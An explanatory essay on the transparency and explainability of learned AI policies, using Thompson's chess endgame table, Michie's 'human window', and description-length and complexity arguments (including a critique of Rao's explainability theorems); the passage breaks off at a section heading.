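# Transparency of AI decision strategies, and why some learned policies cannot be extracted or explained

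## What it means for an AI system's strategy to be transparent

An AI system's decision strategy is transparent when a person can follow how the system gets from a situation to an action. Many systems that decide well are not transparent. Training on examples or rewards produces a very large set of numbers that yields good decisions, but nobody, including the designers, can read those numbers as a plan. Computer scientists and philosophers have asked whether people can turn such numbers into an explicit strategy, and how anyone would check the result. When no explicit strategy can be extracted, engineers who approve safety-critical systems have to decide what to rely on. The problem is older than today's neural networks, and one of its clearest cases is a chess ending with four pieces on the board.

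### The Toronto demonstration

At the 1977 meeting of the International Federation for Information Processing in Toronto, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought a program that played only the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. The queen's side wins this ending from all but a few starting positions, and masters could ordinarily win it against any human opponent. Thompson's program played the rook's side against two International Masters, Hans Berliner (a former world correspondence champion) and Lawrence Day (the Canadian champion). They tried many times and could not win, although every position they faced was winning (Michie and Johnston, *The Creative Computer*, 1984).

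The defence looked bizarre to them. Players learn to keep the king and rook together in this ending to protect the rook from the queen. The program repeatedly separated the two whenever a precise sequence of moves would delay the loss longer.

Thompson had not put any such idea into the program. He had the computer work backwards through every arrangement of the four pieces, about four million once symmetrical cases are removed. The method starts with the positions in which the rook's side has already lost. It adds the positions from which the queen's side can move into one of those, then the positions from which every move by the rook's side leads into the growing set, and repeats these steps until no new positions turn up. This gives each lost position a distance to defeat, and the best defence is the move that keeps that distance longest. The finished table pairs positions with moves,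 and in Toronto the program only looked moves up. *Notes on Queen and King vs. Rook and King* (1980), a file by the computer scientist John McCarthy, shows that such a table is small. Dividing $64^4$ positions by about eight for symmetry gives some two million entries of six bits each. Doubling that, to treat the two players' turns separately, gives roughly Thompson's figure.

Berliner and Day wanted to know the key ideas of the defence. Thompson could not tell them, and the only available answer was that the move was in the table. Donald Michie, the British AI researcher who made the episode known, wrote in 1977 that the program had "no conceptual interface". He meant that nothing in the program corresponded to a goal, a theme or a threat, so there was nothing to report in those terms. *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, reprints his account.

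The defence could be beaten. In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne played the side with the queen against Belle, Bell Laboratories' chess machine, which used a table for the same ending. According to the chess blogger DavidMMIX, in *Browne v Belle*, the first game stopped after 45 moves, when Browne conceded a draw under the rule that allows fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. He then studied the ending and won a second game. A grandmaster with time to study could therefore learn to beat the table, but that is different from being able to state what the table does.

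### Policies, strategies and descriptions of them

A *policy* is the rule, written down or not, that gives a system's action for each situation it can meet. In symbols, it is a function $\pi$ that takes a situation $s$ and returns an action $\pi(s)$, or a probability for each possible action. Thompson's table is a very literal example. A *strategy* is a policy described through goals, plans and reasons that a person can follow, for example "drive the enemy king to the edge of the board". Older texts use the two words interchangeably (Michie and Johnston speak of a table of situation–action pairs as expressing a strategy). The difference mattered to the Toronto players because Thompson had the entire policy but no strategy to offer them.

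*Extraction* means producing an explicit description, such as a set of rules or a program, that reproduces a trained policy. Chess writers have since done something close to it by hand for this ending. The grandmaster John Nunn, in *Secrets of Pawnless Endings*, divides the attacker's task into phases: activate the king, break a defence on the fourth rank, then one on the third, then one on the second, and reach a position known since 1777 in which the defender must soon lose the rook. A person can learn this method, but it does not match the table everywhere, since a slightly longer but more systematic win is sometimes easier for a human to find.

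When people build a simpler model to imitate a trained one and read the simpler model in its place, that model is a *surrogate*. Its *fidelity* is how closely it agrees with the policy it describes on a stated set of situations. If $D$ is a way of drawing situations and $\hat\pi$ is the surrogate, then one common measure is

$$F = \Pr_{s \sim D}\left[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\right].$$

A fidelity figure means little without $D$, the set of situations on which it was measured. A surrogate that agrees with a four-million-entry table on 99 percent of positions disagrees on 40,000 of them. If these disagreements fell at random, a thirty-move defence would match the table on every move with probability $0.99^{30}$, or about 74 percent. But they need not fall at random. A simple imitation would be most likely to miss the odd-looking moves that defeated Berliner and Day, and a good opponent steers towards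 positions where such moves matter.

### How a network acquires a policy

A table works only where a computer can list every situation. For the full game of chess, van Emden and Vellino cite an estimate of $10^{50}$ legal positions, far more than any computer could store. A neural network replaces the list with a formula. It turns the situation into numbers and passes them through many layers of multiplication, addition and simple non-linear steps. The last layer gives a score for each action. The formula's adjustable numbers, called weights and written together as $\theta$, determine the policy, $\pi_\theta$.

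One way to set them is imitation. The designers collect situations $s_i$ together with the actions $a_i$ that some expert took, and a program adjusts the weights so as to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i),$$

a quantity that is small when the network gives high probability to the expert's choices. The adjustment is mechanical. For each weight the program computes whether a slight increase would raise or lower $L$, moves the weight slightly in the better direction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The examples contain what the expert did. They usually contain nothing about why.

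The other way is reward. The system acts, and a scoring rule written by the designers returns a number, such as 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one. In the simplest version of the method the program then updates the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $G$ is the total reward that followed the action and $\alpha$ is a small step size. Actions that came before high rewards become more probable. No expert has to appear anywhere in this process, so the resulting policy can contain moves that no person has ever considered, and there may be no human account of them to recover. Developers often combine the two methods: a language model first learns to continue human text and then goes through further training on rewards.

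In both cases the designers specify the network's layout, the data or the reward, and the rule for changing the weights. They can explain all of this, but none of it has the form "when the king is exposed, attack it". If the finished policy has such a pattern, it came from training and is spread over many weights, and the designers have to discover it as anyone else would. Thompson was in much the same position with his table, because he had written the backward calculation and not the defence. His table was easier to read in one respect, because each entry gave one move for one position, while a single weight in a network usually affects a great many situations.

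### Transparent to whom, and for what purpose

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton complained that researchers used "interpretability" to mean different things. One of these was transparency, which he divided into three kinds. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that someone can state. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it settles on a single solution. Lipton also observed that simulatability depends as much on a model's size as on its type, so a large decision tree can be harder to work through than a small neural network.

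Different people need different kinds of transparency. A nurse who has to calculate a risk score when the computers are down needs a simulatable model. An auditor checking whether a lending model gives weight to an applicant's postcode needs decomposability, at least for that input. Algorithmic transparency is mostly useful to developers, who may want to know whether a second training run would reach the same result. Even complete algorithmic transparency can leave the finished policy unexplained.

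In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher of science Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows about a computation. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, *structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and *run* transparency is knowledge of what actually happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. A scientist using a model to learn about the world wants to know the algorithm, while a programmer looking for an error wants to know the code. An accident investigator needs to know about the run, because a faulty chip or a corrupted file can cause a disaster even when the algorithm and code are correct.

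Paul Humphreys had earlier defined opacity relative to the knower in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). He calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the steps that bear on whether its result deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Study can reduce ordinary opacity, as Browne's month with the queen ending illustrates, but it cannot remove essential opacity. A process that is essentially opaque to one kind of knower might not be to another.

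Thompson's table does fairly well by these standards. Its procedure is simple and anyone can check it. Each entry has a plain meaning. A person with a printout could find the right move by hand, and a log of the game would show which entries the program read. The table does less well on Humphreys' test, because no human being can take in four million entries, though someone checking a single move needs only one of them. Yet Berliner and Day, who had asked for the reasons behind its moves, got no answer. Creel's functional transparency comes closest to what they wanted, but the algorithm here is "look up the position", and knowing that would not have answered their question. These definitions chiefly concern the mechanism that delivers a move rather than the reasons for it.

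It seems better, then, to specify to whom a policy is transparent, meaning who can follow its workings well enough to predict, check or correct it. A person may have one of these abilities without the others. Day, for example, could have used the printout to check any move the program made, but he could not have predicted the next move without it.

How much transparency a system should have also depends on its job. Michie and Johnston were content to leave many programs opaque. They saw little reason for a project manager to examine how a computer works out a schedule if the schedule is better than the manager's own. They asked for more transparency when a problem is so hard that a person and a machine have to solve it together, or when lives or the management of an economy depend on the result.

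### Explaining one decision and explaining the policy

Suppose Day had asked why, in one particular position, the program moved its rook away from its king. The backward calculation shows that this move delays defeat for, say, 25 moves, and that every alternative loses sooner. That is a true and complete explanation of the decision, but it would not have helped him predict what the program would do two moves later, because it applies only to that position.

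An explanation of a policy has to cover situations that nobody has asked about yet, so a collection of explanations of single decisions does not automatically explain the policy. A thousand explained moves cover 0.025 percent of Thompson's table, and any pattern a reader notices among them is a conjecture about the rest that has to be tested on new positions. For a network that takes in images or text, the explained share is even smaller.

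The gap narrows when the explanation of a decision includes parts of the policy itself. Mycin, a 1970s medical program that diagnosed blood infections, used hand-written rules and could display the ones that had led to a diagnosis. A doctor who read such a rule learned something that also applied to the next patient, and could object to the rule. Michie and Johnston thought this mattered a good deal. They wanted decisions to be "not only scrutable but refutable", so that a user could find the faulty premise and reject the conclusion.

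The kind of explanation someone needs depends on what they have to decide. Someone refused a loan wants the reasons for that refusal, and the bank's treatment of other applicants may matter only as a comparison. A regulator deciding whether to license a system has no particular decision to ask about, because the system has not yet made the decisions that matter. Supervisors have a particular decision to judge, but they also need to understand something of the policy behind it. Michie and Johnston imagine air traffic controllers watching a computer send East Coast flights to Dallas for no visible reason, the equivalent of separating king and rook. Without some grasp of the computer's policy, the controllers cannot tell whether the decision is a malfunction or part of a sound policy they do not understand. Operators at the Hoogovens steel mill in the Netherlands had already met this difficulty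 in practice.

### The human window

Michie proposed choosing the form of a program with its human readers in mind. The queen ending suited this purpose because a program can play it perfectly in several quite different ways. Van Emden and Vellino set out four, which differ in how much they store and how much they compute.

| Program for the ending | What it stores | What it computes during play | Can a person understand it? | Can a person carry it out? |
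|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | The rules of chess | The whole tree of moves and replies | Yes | No |
| Subgames with search | Tests that assign a position to a stage, and a goal for each stage | A short search within the stage | Yes | Yes, if the stages are few |
| Rules for moves | Tests that assign a class of positions to a move | Which test the position passes | Yes, if the tests use familiar concepts | Yes |
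| Look-up table | About four million positions with their moves | One look-up | No, it gives no reasons | Yes |

Full search needs only the rules of chess and the principle that what is good for one side is bad for the other. A person can check such a program for errors fairly easily. But nobody could carry out the search, because the number of lines grows exponentially with depth and human short-term memory fails after a few layers. By contrast, anybody can use the table, which Van Emden and Vellino compare to a telephone directory, but no entry shows how its move helps.

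One can build the intermediate programs by starting from either the table or search. Starting from the table, one gathers all the positions for which it gives the same move $m$ and looks for features they share. A rule that tests for those features can then replace thousands of entries. Starting from search, a chess expert divides the ending into stages, much like Nunn's phases, each with a goal that makes the rest of the win easier, and the program searches only as far as the next goal. With ten moves available at each turn, a search sixty turns deep has to cover about $10^{60}$ lines, while six searches of ten turns each cover about $6 \times 10^{10}$ in total. That is still too many for a person, who would need goals only a few moves away to play from such a program.

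The *human window* is Michie's name for the range of programs that a person can both understand and carry out. He and Johnston estimated that a person can make about 18 mental discriminations a second, hold seven items in short-term memory and retrieve something from long-term memory in two seconds, with an error of perhaps 50 percent in each figure. A program outside the window requires more calculation or more storage than these limits allow.

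The two accounts disagree about full search. Van Emden and Vellino call it intelligible but not executable, whereas Michie and Johnston say no person could take it in, because asking for reasons would return a tree of perhaps a hundred million nodes. I think both can be right because they describe different objects.

In Creel's terms, the search program's algorithm is transparent, because its text is a page or two that anyone can read. A run of the program is not transparent, at least to a human reader, because the record of even one run is too long for anyone to read.

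A more serious disagreement is over whether making a program intelligible makes it perform worse. Michie and Johnston held that designers would have to sacrifice performance for intelligibility, because the most efficient way for a machine to solve a problem is rarely a human way. Van Emden and Vellino argue that economy and intelligibility go together for this ending. They plot every program for the task by the memory and processing it needs, and keep those that no other program beats on both counts. The curve through these programs bends towards the origin, because compressing a table or speeding up a search with stored results brings diminishing returns. The curve of computers available at a given price bends the other way. The cheapest computer that can do the job lies where the two curves touch, somewhere in the middle, near the programs that use stages and rules.

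The argument is ingenious, but it relies on the general shape of the curves rather than measured costs. Van Emden and Vellino concede that it assumes an idealised market, because even the cheapest real computer can store the whole table for this ending. Cheap storage has favoured tables, as Michie and Johnston feared. By 2018, chess programmers had completed a table for all endings with up to seven pieces, which takes up 18.4 terabytes. Van Emden and Vellino also did not test their placement of the window on actual players.

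There is some evidence that programmers can deliberately produce strategies that people can understand. Machine learning usually aimed to make information more accurate, more plentiful or cheaper to deliver, and Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, added the aim of making it intelligible to the user. Shapiro, in a thesis on deriving chess rules from examples, reported that earlier programs of this kind had produced rules their users could not understand. He structured the problem and had an expert supply the examples, and the resulting rules classified endgame positions correctly in a form people could understand. However, this method relied on the expert's concepts from the start. A network trained on rewards has no such help, and for some policies, every faithful description may be too long for a person to use.

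## Why some policies have no short and faithful description

Most possible policies have no short description, and simple counting proves it. Take policies that receive ten yes-or-no facts and return one yes-or-no decision. Ten facts can combine in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways, and a policy can answer yes or no to each combination, so there are $2^{1024}$ such policies. A computer can store any rule, program or explanation as a string of bits, and the number of strings with at most 1,000 bits is

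$$1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^{1000} = 2^{1001} - 1.$$

In any fixed language, a string describes at most one policy. There are fewer than $2^{1001}$ strings of 1,000 bits or less, so fewer than one in 8 million of the $2^{1024}$ policies can have a description that short. Nearly all of these policies take about as many bits to describe as to list answer by answer.

However, training does not pick policies at random. For a network that sorts black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels (784 bits) into two classes, a typical function on such images would take about $2^{784}$ bits to write down, a number with 237 digits. A network with a million 32-bit weights can be described in 32 million bits plus a short program to run it, so its policy is one of the extremely rare ones with a comparatively short description. A human reader would need a description thousands of times shorter, and the counting argument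 does not settle whether one exists.

### Description length and the complexity gap

The *description length* of a function, also called its Kolmogorov complexity after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it. If $U$ is a computer that can run any program, then

$$K(g) = \min\{|p| : U(p,x) = g(x) \text{ for every input } x\}.$$

Switching to another programming language changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. No general method can compute $K$, because that would require knowing what every shorter program eventually does, and some of those programs run forever with no sign that they will.

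Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, used this measure to look for limits on explanation. Rao treats an explanation as a function $g$ that approximates the policy $f$, and counts it as interpretable if $K(g)$ is at most some threshold $k$. The *explanation error function*

$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \inf_{K(g) \le k} \mathcal{E}(f,g)$$

is the smallest error that any explanation of at most $k$ bits can achieve. The error $\mathcal{E}$ may be an average over the situations that occur or the largest error on any input. Rao also defines the reverse quantity, $\kappa_f(\delta)$, which is the fewest bits that keep the error within $\delta$.

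Rao's main result, the complexity gap theorem, states that any explanation $g$ significantly simpler than $f$ must differ from $f$ on at least one input. This is because if $g$ matched $f$ everywhere, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ could not be larger than $K(g)$.

The theorem is correct, but it does little more than restate the definition. It guarantees only one disagreement, possibly on an input that will never occur in practice. It also compares the explanation's length with $K(f)$, and a network's size gives only an upper limit on $K(f)$. For example, a million-weight network trained until it computes exactly whether its input contains an odd number of ones can be explained exactly in one line.

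Mathematicians can prove that almost all functions are complex, but they cannot use that result to rule out a short explanation for a particular large network. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the obstacle, a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. For any formal system of proof, there is a limit $L$ such that the system contains no proof that a specific string has a description length above $L$. On typical machines, $L$ is often no more than a few thousand bits, while frontier AI models hold terabytes.

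Rao also argues that a random function has no short explanation, even a rough one. For a random yes-or-no function of $n$ bits, Rao claims that every explanation shorter than about $2^n - n$ bits will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is false, because an explanation can store the answers for three quarters of the inputs and, for the rest, always give whichever answer is more common among them. Such an explanation is wrong on at most an eighth of the inputs, and for large $n$ it is well under the supposed limit. The error comes late in the proof, where Rao multiplies a probability of $e^{-2^n/8}$ by nearly $2^{2^n - n}$ candidate explanations and treats the product as tiny, when it is enormous.

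The same reasoning holds for explanations up to about 18 percent as long as the full list of answers, so most functions have no very short description that is even roughly right. With ten-bit inputs, for example, fewer than one function in a thousand has a description of 173 bits or less that is right on three quarters of the inputs.

### Average error and rare cases

Rao extends the gap theorem to average error, claiming that this error stays above zero for every $k$ below $K(f)$. For a finite set of inputs, this holds if every input has some chance of occurring, but it can fail if some never occur.

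For that case, Rao constructs a simpler function that matches $f$ on the inputs that do occur. Rao argues that this function plus a list of corrections for the other inputs would describe $f$ in fewer than $K(f)$ bits, which is impossible. But the corrections can take as many bits as the simplification saved. Suppose a policy takes ten bits as input, always answers no when the first bit is 0, and gives patternless answers to the 512 inputs whose first bit is 1. Describing it takes roughly 512 bits. If the first bit happens always to be 0, then "always answer no" has an average error of zero, and correcting it to recover the full policy takes about 512 bits.

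If the first input signals a failed sensor, and engineers test the explanation only on data from normal operation, the explanation will score perfectly even though it does not describe what the policy does in any emergency.

An average can also hide rare cases that do occur. Suppose a controller shuts down a chemical plant on one reading in 10,000. The surrogate "never shut down" agrees with the controller 99.99 percent of the time and takes a few bits to describe, yet it omits the decision people most need to understand. One remedy is to weight each disagreement by its cost $w(s)$:

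$$E_w = \sum_s D(s)\, w(s)\, \mathbf{1}[g(s) \ne f(s)],$$

where $D(s)$ is the probability of situation $s$ and the last factor is 1 when the two policies disagree and 0 otherwise. If a missed shutdown costs 10,000 times as much as an unnecessary one, "never shut down" scores 1, which is about as bad as a surrogate that shuts the plant down at every reading. The weights have to come from people who know the plant, since nothing in the theory of description length supplies them.

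Worst-case error would also detect the missed shutdown. But for yes-or-no decisions, it equals 1 if the explanation and the policy disagree on even one input, so it cannot distinguish an explanation with one harmless exception from one that is wrong throughout.

### Policies with many inputs

Many policies return a number, such as a dose or a steering angle, and a small change in the situation usually changes that number only slightly. A function is *$L$-Lipschitz* if $|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\lVert x - y\rVert$ for all inputs, so $L$ limits its steepness. For such a function with $d$ inputs between 0 and 1, Rao divides the input space into $m^d$ cubes and records one value for each, which gives an error of at most $L\sqrt{d}/(2m)$. With $L = 1$ and a tolerance $\delta$ of 0.1, two inputs require $8^2 = 64$ values, and ten inputs require $16^{10}$, about 1.1 trillion. For a fixed number of inputs,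 Rao's formula for the length of the description is of order $(L/\delta)^d \log(L/\delta)$, with $d$ in the exponent.

This calculation shows how many bits are enough, but not how many are necessary. A policy that always returns 0.5 is also Lipschitz, and one line describes it however many inputs it has. Rao also gives a lower limit on the error, of at least the order of $L \cdot 2^{-k/d}$, and takes it to confirm that exponential growth is unavoidable. But solving it for $k$ gives only about $d \log_2(L/\delta)$ bits, which is some 33 bits for ten inputs in the example and grows in proportion to $d$. The limit also fails for the constant policy, whose one-line description has no error.

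A different count does prove that description length grows exponentially with the number of inputs for the hardest functions. If we divide the ten-dimensional space into $4^{10}$ cubes, about a million, and put a cone of slope 1 in the middle of each, pointing either up or down, every pattern of ups and downs gives a Lipschitz function. The cones are 0.125 high, so any two patterns differ by 0.25 somewhere, and no single description can be within 0.1 of both. There are $2^{4^{10}}$ patterns, so most need a description of about a million bits. With two inputs, the same construction gives only 16 bits.

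Trained policies may be far more regular than a field of random cones, and their inputs may be less varied than they look. Rao points out that if data with 1,000 measurements lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10 rather than 1,000. Even so, ten inputs were already enough for a grid of a trillion cubes.

A common response is to explain only the region around one decision, as the widely used tools LIME and SHAP do. Rao supports such local explanations with a theorem stating that an explanation within radius $r$ of a given input needs only about $\log(Lr/\delta)$ bits, whatever the number of inputs. This is right for a small region, because if $r$ is at most $\delta/L$, the policy's value at the centre is accurate enough for the whole region. For a larger region, Rao divides it into as many as $(Lr/\delta)^d$ parts, up to a constant factor, and uses a program that returns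 "the appropriate constant" for each part, but does not count the bits needed to store those constants. With ten inputs, $L = 1$, a tolerance of 0.1 and a radius of 0.5, there would be roughly ten million constants.

Local explanations are short because each covers only a small part of the space. Covering the whole space would take about as many of them as there are cubes in the grid.

### Length depends on vocabulary

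The terms a description may use can matter more than any of these limits. The *parity* of a set of bits is odd if an odd number of them are ones, and even otherwise. Suppose a policy says yes when the parity of 20 bits is odd, and the description must be a decision tree that tests one bit at each step. Changing any bit changes the answer, so every branch must test all 20 bits, and the tree needs $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ leaves. A list of if–then rules for the yes cases would need half as many rules as the tree has leaves, with 20 conditions in each rule. If the description may refer to the number of ones, the whole policy is "say yes if the number of ones is odd", which is easy to apply by hand.

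Switching between general programming languages is guaranteed to lengthen the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, but this guarantee does not cover decision trees, which are much more restricted. Even between two general languages, the added length could be thousands of bits. That is negligible beside terabytes of weights, but could easily exceed the length of an explanation that a person could use.

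When researchers fail to extract a small tree from a network, they learn about the limits of trees. A reader who knows one more concept might need only a sentence to understand the policy. But a new term can also make a description look shorter than it is. Someone could call the contents of Thompson's chess table "the Thompson defence" and describe the policy in those three words, but the reader would still need four million entries to know what the name meant. The length of a description should therefore include the explanation of any new term, unless the reader can also use that term for many other problems.

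In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) divide the length of a description of a model's behaviour into two parts, the explanation and the corrections that would make it exact. They write that the length of the explanation depends on the reader's goals, prior knowledge and computing ability. The length of the corrections, like any fidelity figure, depends on the chosen set of situations. They then look for the shortest explanation that reaches a stated level of faithfulness. The explanation must match the model's outputs and also be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component does.

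Their division is useful for judging a surrogate, such as the earlier one that agrees with Thompson's table on 99 percent of positions. Identifying one of four million positions takes 22 bits and giving its move takes six, so listing the 40,000 exceptions would take about 1.1 million bits. That is about a twentieth of the table's 24 million bits, but still too much for anyone to memorise. If the exceptions had a pattern, a further rule might replace most of the list.

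### A training run is itself a short description

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its success is a serious problem for arguments from description length. Finzi and colleagues observe that the games' rules and AlphaZero's learning algorithm are simple to describe, yet the trained networks are large and play better than any human. Judged by Kolmogorov complexity, the networks have learned almost nothing, a conclusion Finzi and colleagues consider clearly mistaken.

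The reason is that one can write a program that carries out the entire training run and then applies the finished network. If the run is deterministic, this program computes exactly the same policy $f$, and so

$$K(f) \le |\text{rules}| + |\text{learning program}| + |\text{random seed}| + c,$$

where the seed is the number that fixes all the "random" choices and $c$ is a small constant. None of these terms grows with the number of weights, apart from the few digits that state the network's size. By Rao's definitions, this program is an explanation with zero error, and it is interpretable if the threshold $k$ is anywhere above its length. Description length alone therefore cannot show that a self-play policy is inexplicable.

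The objection has limits. Large training runs use many processors, and small differences in timing or rounding can change the result. The description would then have to record those differences. A language model's description would also have to include its training text, or a way to regenerate it, so the formula gives a much weaker limit for language models.

Finzi and colleagues use the same idea to measure how much information a network contains. They note that the size of the stored weights can greatly overestimate this, especially for a large model trained on little data, so they encode the training process instead. In one version, a sender and a receiver train identical networks on the same stream of data, and the sender encodes each new item using the network's current predictions. Early items take more bits because the network still predicts badly. The total of these extra bits, roughly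 the area between the training loss curve and the final loss, is the estimate of how much information the network has absorbed.

Thompson's table has a short description for the same reason, since the rules of chess and his backward calculation fit on a few pages. But reading those pages would not have helped Berliner and Day find a single move. Similarly, AlphaZero's training program does not usefully explain how AlphaZero plays, because predicting even one move from it requires repeating the whole training run.

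### Descriptions that are short and quick to use

A person needs a description that is quick enough to apply as well as short enough to learn. A policy may have some descriptions that are short enough and others that are quick enough, but none that is both.

| Policy | Short description | Work to get one answer from it | Quick description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 20 bits | "Yes if the number of ones is odd" | Counting the ones | The same sentence |
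| Random answers to 20-bit questions | Almost certainly none | – | A list of 1,048,576 answers |
| Defence with the rook against the queen | The rules of chess and the backward calculation | The entire calculation | A table of about four million entries |
| Deterministic self-play policy | The rules, the learning program and the seed | The entire training run | The network's weights |

In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), the physicist Charles Bennett describes *logical depth*, a measure he had devised for objects with short descriptions and long histories. An object's logical depth is roughly the time that a program of nearly the shortest possible length takes to produce it. More exactly, an object is $d$-deep with $s$ bits of significance if every program that produces it in less than time $d$ is at least $s$ bits longer than it needs to be. Bennett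 thinks of those extra bits as ad hoc assumptions. A random list of answers is shallow, because a program that prints it directly is fast and about as short as any other program that produces it.

Bennett illustrates depth with a history of life on earth in which a deterministic pseudorandom choice replaces every chance event. The organisms in that world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program would generate them all, but they would be about as deep as real ones. A self-play training run is very similar, in that fixing its seed shortens the description of the finished weights but leaves their depth about the same.

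Under Bennett's "slow growth law", a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Producing a deep object from a shallow one therefore takes a long computation, though not every long computation produces depth. According to Bennett, proving that a particular object is deep takes exponential effort, so such a proof is infeasible for anything the size of a network. A deep object can still have a usable explanation. If $s$ were only a hundred bits, a person could learn the extra bits and save the time. An explanation becomes impractical when the extra bits run into the millions, as they do for Thompson's table.

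Depth concerns the time needed to produce a whole object, while a user generally wants one answer at a time. *Time-bounded* description length fits that situation better:

$$K^t(f) = \min\{|p| : U(p,x) = f(x) \text{ within } t \text{ steps, for every } x\}.$$

When the time limit $t$ is large enough for a complete training run, the training code serves as a short description of the self-play policy. The weights may be the shortest description anyone has if $t$ allows only one pass through the network. Even that pass would take a person far too long by hand, since a million weights can mean a million multiplications. The human window amounts to a limit on both $t$ and the length of $p$.

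Whether a policy counts as simple depends heavily on how the measure counts running time. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. A training run of $10^{20}$ steps then adds only about 66 bits, so the self-play policy still counts as simple. Levin's measure is useful in the theory of search, but a fixed time limit is closer to a person's situation.

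Finzi and colleagues build a time limit into their own measure, *epiplexity*. From all the programs that can predict a set of data within the limit, they choose the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed for the program and the part of the data that remains unpredictable. Epiplexity is the length of that program, which can exceed the length of the program that generated the data. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few rules govern a grid of cells, and an observer with unlimited time could simulate them. An observer with less time does better to learn what kinds of moving objects appear on the grid and how they behave.

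A good account of AlphaZero's play would presumably resemble that catalogue of objects. It would be longer than the rules of chess and the learning program combined, and much more useful to a player. The mathematics does not yet show how long such a catalogue must be. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if certain functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, some data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size. For a trillion bits of data, that lower bound would be on the order of 40 bits, which anyone could learn.

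Michie (1989) had already extended these doubts beyond the chess ending. In a lecture in Edmonton during that year's computer chess championship, later revised as *Brute Force in Chess and Science* (1990), he held that machine strategies are "not necessarily explainable". He separated limits on the theories people can construct from limits on the solutions they can grasp. This distinction is useful because a machine might supply a theory that no person could have constructed, and people might still be unable to understand it. He expected a similar impasse in science and gave the prediction of proteins as an example. The counting argument supports his cautious wording because it shows that some strategies have no short description in any given language, but it cannot establish that a particular machine's strategy is one of them.

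### The claim that regulation faces an impossible choice

In the last major theorem, Rao applies the complexity gap to law and concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible explanation error all at once. Rao argues that sufficiently capable systems will have descriptions longer than people can handle, that every interpretable explanation will therefore contain errors, and that these errors will become significant as the gap widens.

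The last step does not follow. The lower limit Rao relies on is the smallest possible difference between a correct output and an incorrect one, which does not change as the policy becomes more complex. It is 1 for yes-or-no decisions, whether there is one disagreement or many, and zero for outputs on a continuous scale. The limit applies only to worst-case error, so the average error could still be too small for a regulator to care about.

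A policy's capability is also a poor guide to the length of its description. Given enough time, a very short program would play perfect chess by full search, while a mediocre player trained on thousands of amateur games could have a much longer description. The perfect player could satisfy all three conditions in Rao's definitions, which suggests that the definition of "interpretable" is too broad when it ignores running time.

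Rao also suggests that Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act may contain a contradiction for complex models, because it requires a system to be both accurate and transparent enough for users to interpret its output. But interpreting an output does not require a short function that reproduces the entire policy. A doctor, for example, might interpret a warning correctly after learning which measurements triggered it and how often such warnings are false.

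A weaker version of Rao's point is correct. If a rule requires an explanation of at most $k$ bits with an error of at most $\delta$, and $k$ is less than $\kappa_f(\delta)$, nobody can comply. Rao sensibly recommends that regulators state the permitted error and length, and the purpose and situations they apply to. Rao also recommends checking whether a requirement is feasible before imposing it, which is harder, because no general method can compute $\kappa_f(\delta)$. A developer can show that a requirement is feasible by producing an explanation that meets it, but a developer who fails to produce one may just not have found it.

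## Why an explanation can be hard to find and hard to check even when it exists

A decision may have a short explanation that would take too long to find. Suppose three people vote yes or no, and the policy returns yes if at least two of them vote yes. The first two vote yes and the third votes no, so the policy returns yes. A *sufficient reason* for this answer is a set of input values that guarantees it whatever the other inputs are. The first two votes are a sufficient reason, because the policy returns yes however the third person votes. Any sufficient reason must include both of them, because if either person voted no instead, only one yes vote would remain.

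With three voters, trying every set of fixed votes with every way of filling in the others means checking 27 cases, because each vote is either fixed, free and set to 0, or free and set to 1. With 50 voters there are $3^{50}$ cases, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$. A computer that checked a billion a second would need about 23 million years.

A majority vote has a shortcut for finding a smallest sufficient reason. If 50 people vote and the rule requires 26 yes votes, any 26 of the yes votes form such a reason. The shortcut exists because the rule has such a simple form. Complexity theory can show which kinds of model always have a shortcut and which probably do not.

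### Five classes of problem

Complexity theorists sort problems by how the work grows with input size. *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of that size. *NP* contains those in which every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check that quickly, such as a completed sudoku. In *coNP*, every no answer has such a proof, for example a counterexample to a claim about all cases. The *second level of the polynomial hierarchy*, written $\Sigma_2^p$, contains problems that ask whether some choice works against every response. *#P* contains counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are.

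A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. Researchers strongly believe that no fast method exists for the complete problems of the last four classes, but nobody has proved it. Searching for a small sufficient reason has the $\Sigma_2^p$ form because it means deciding whether there is a set of at most $k$ inputs such that every way of filling in the rest gives the same answer.

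### Four questions about one decision

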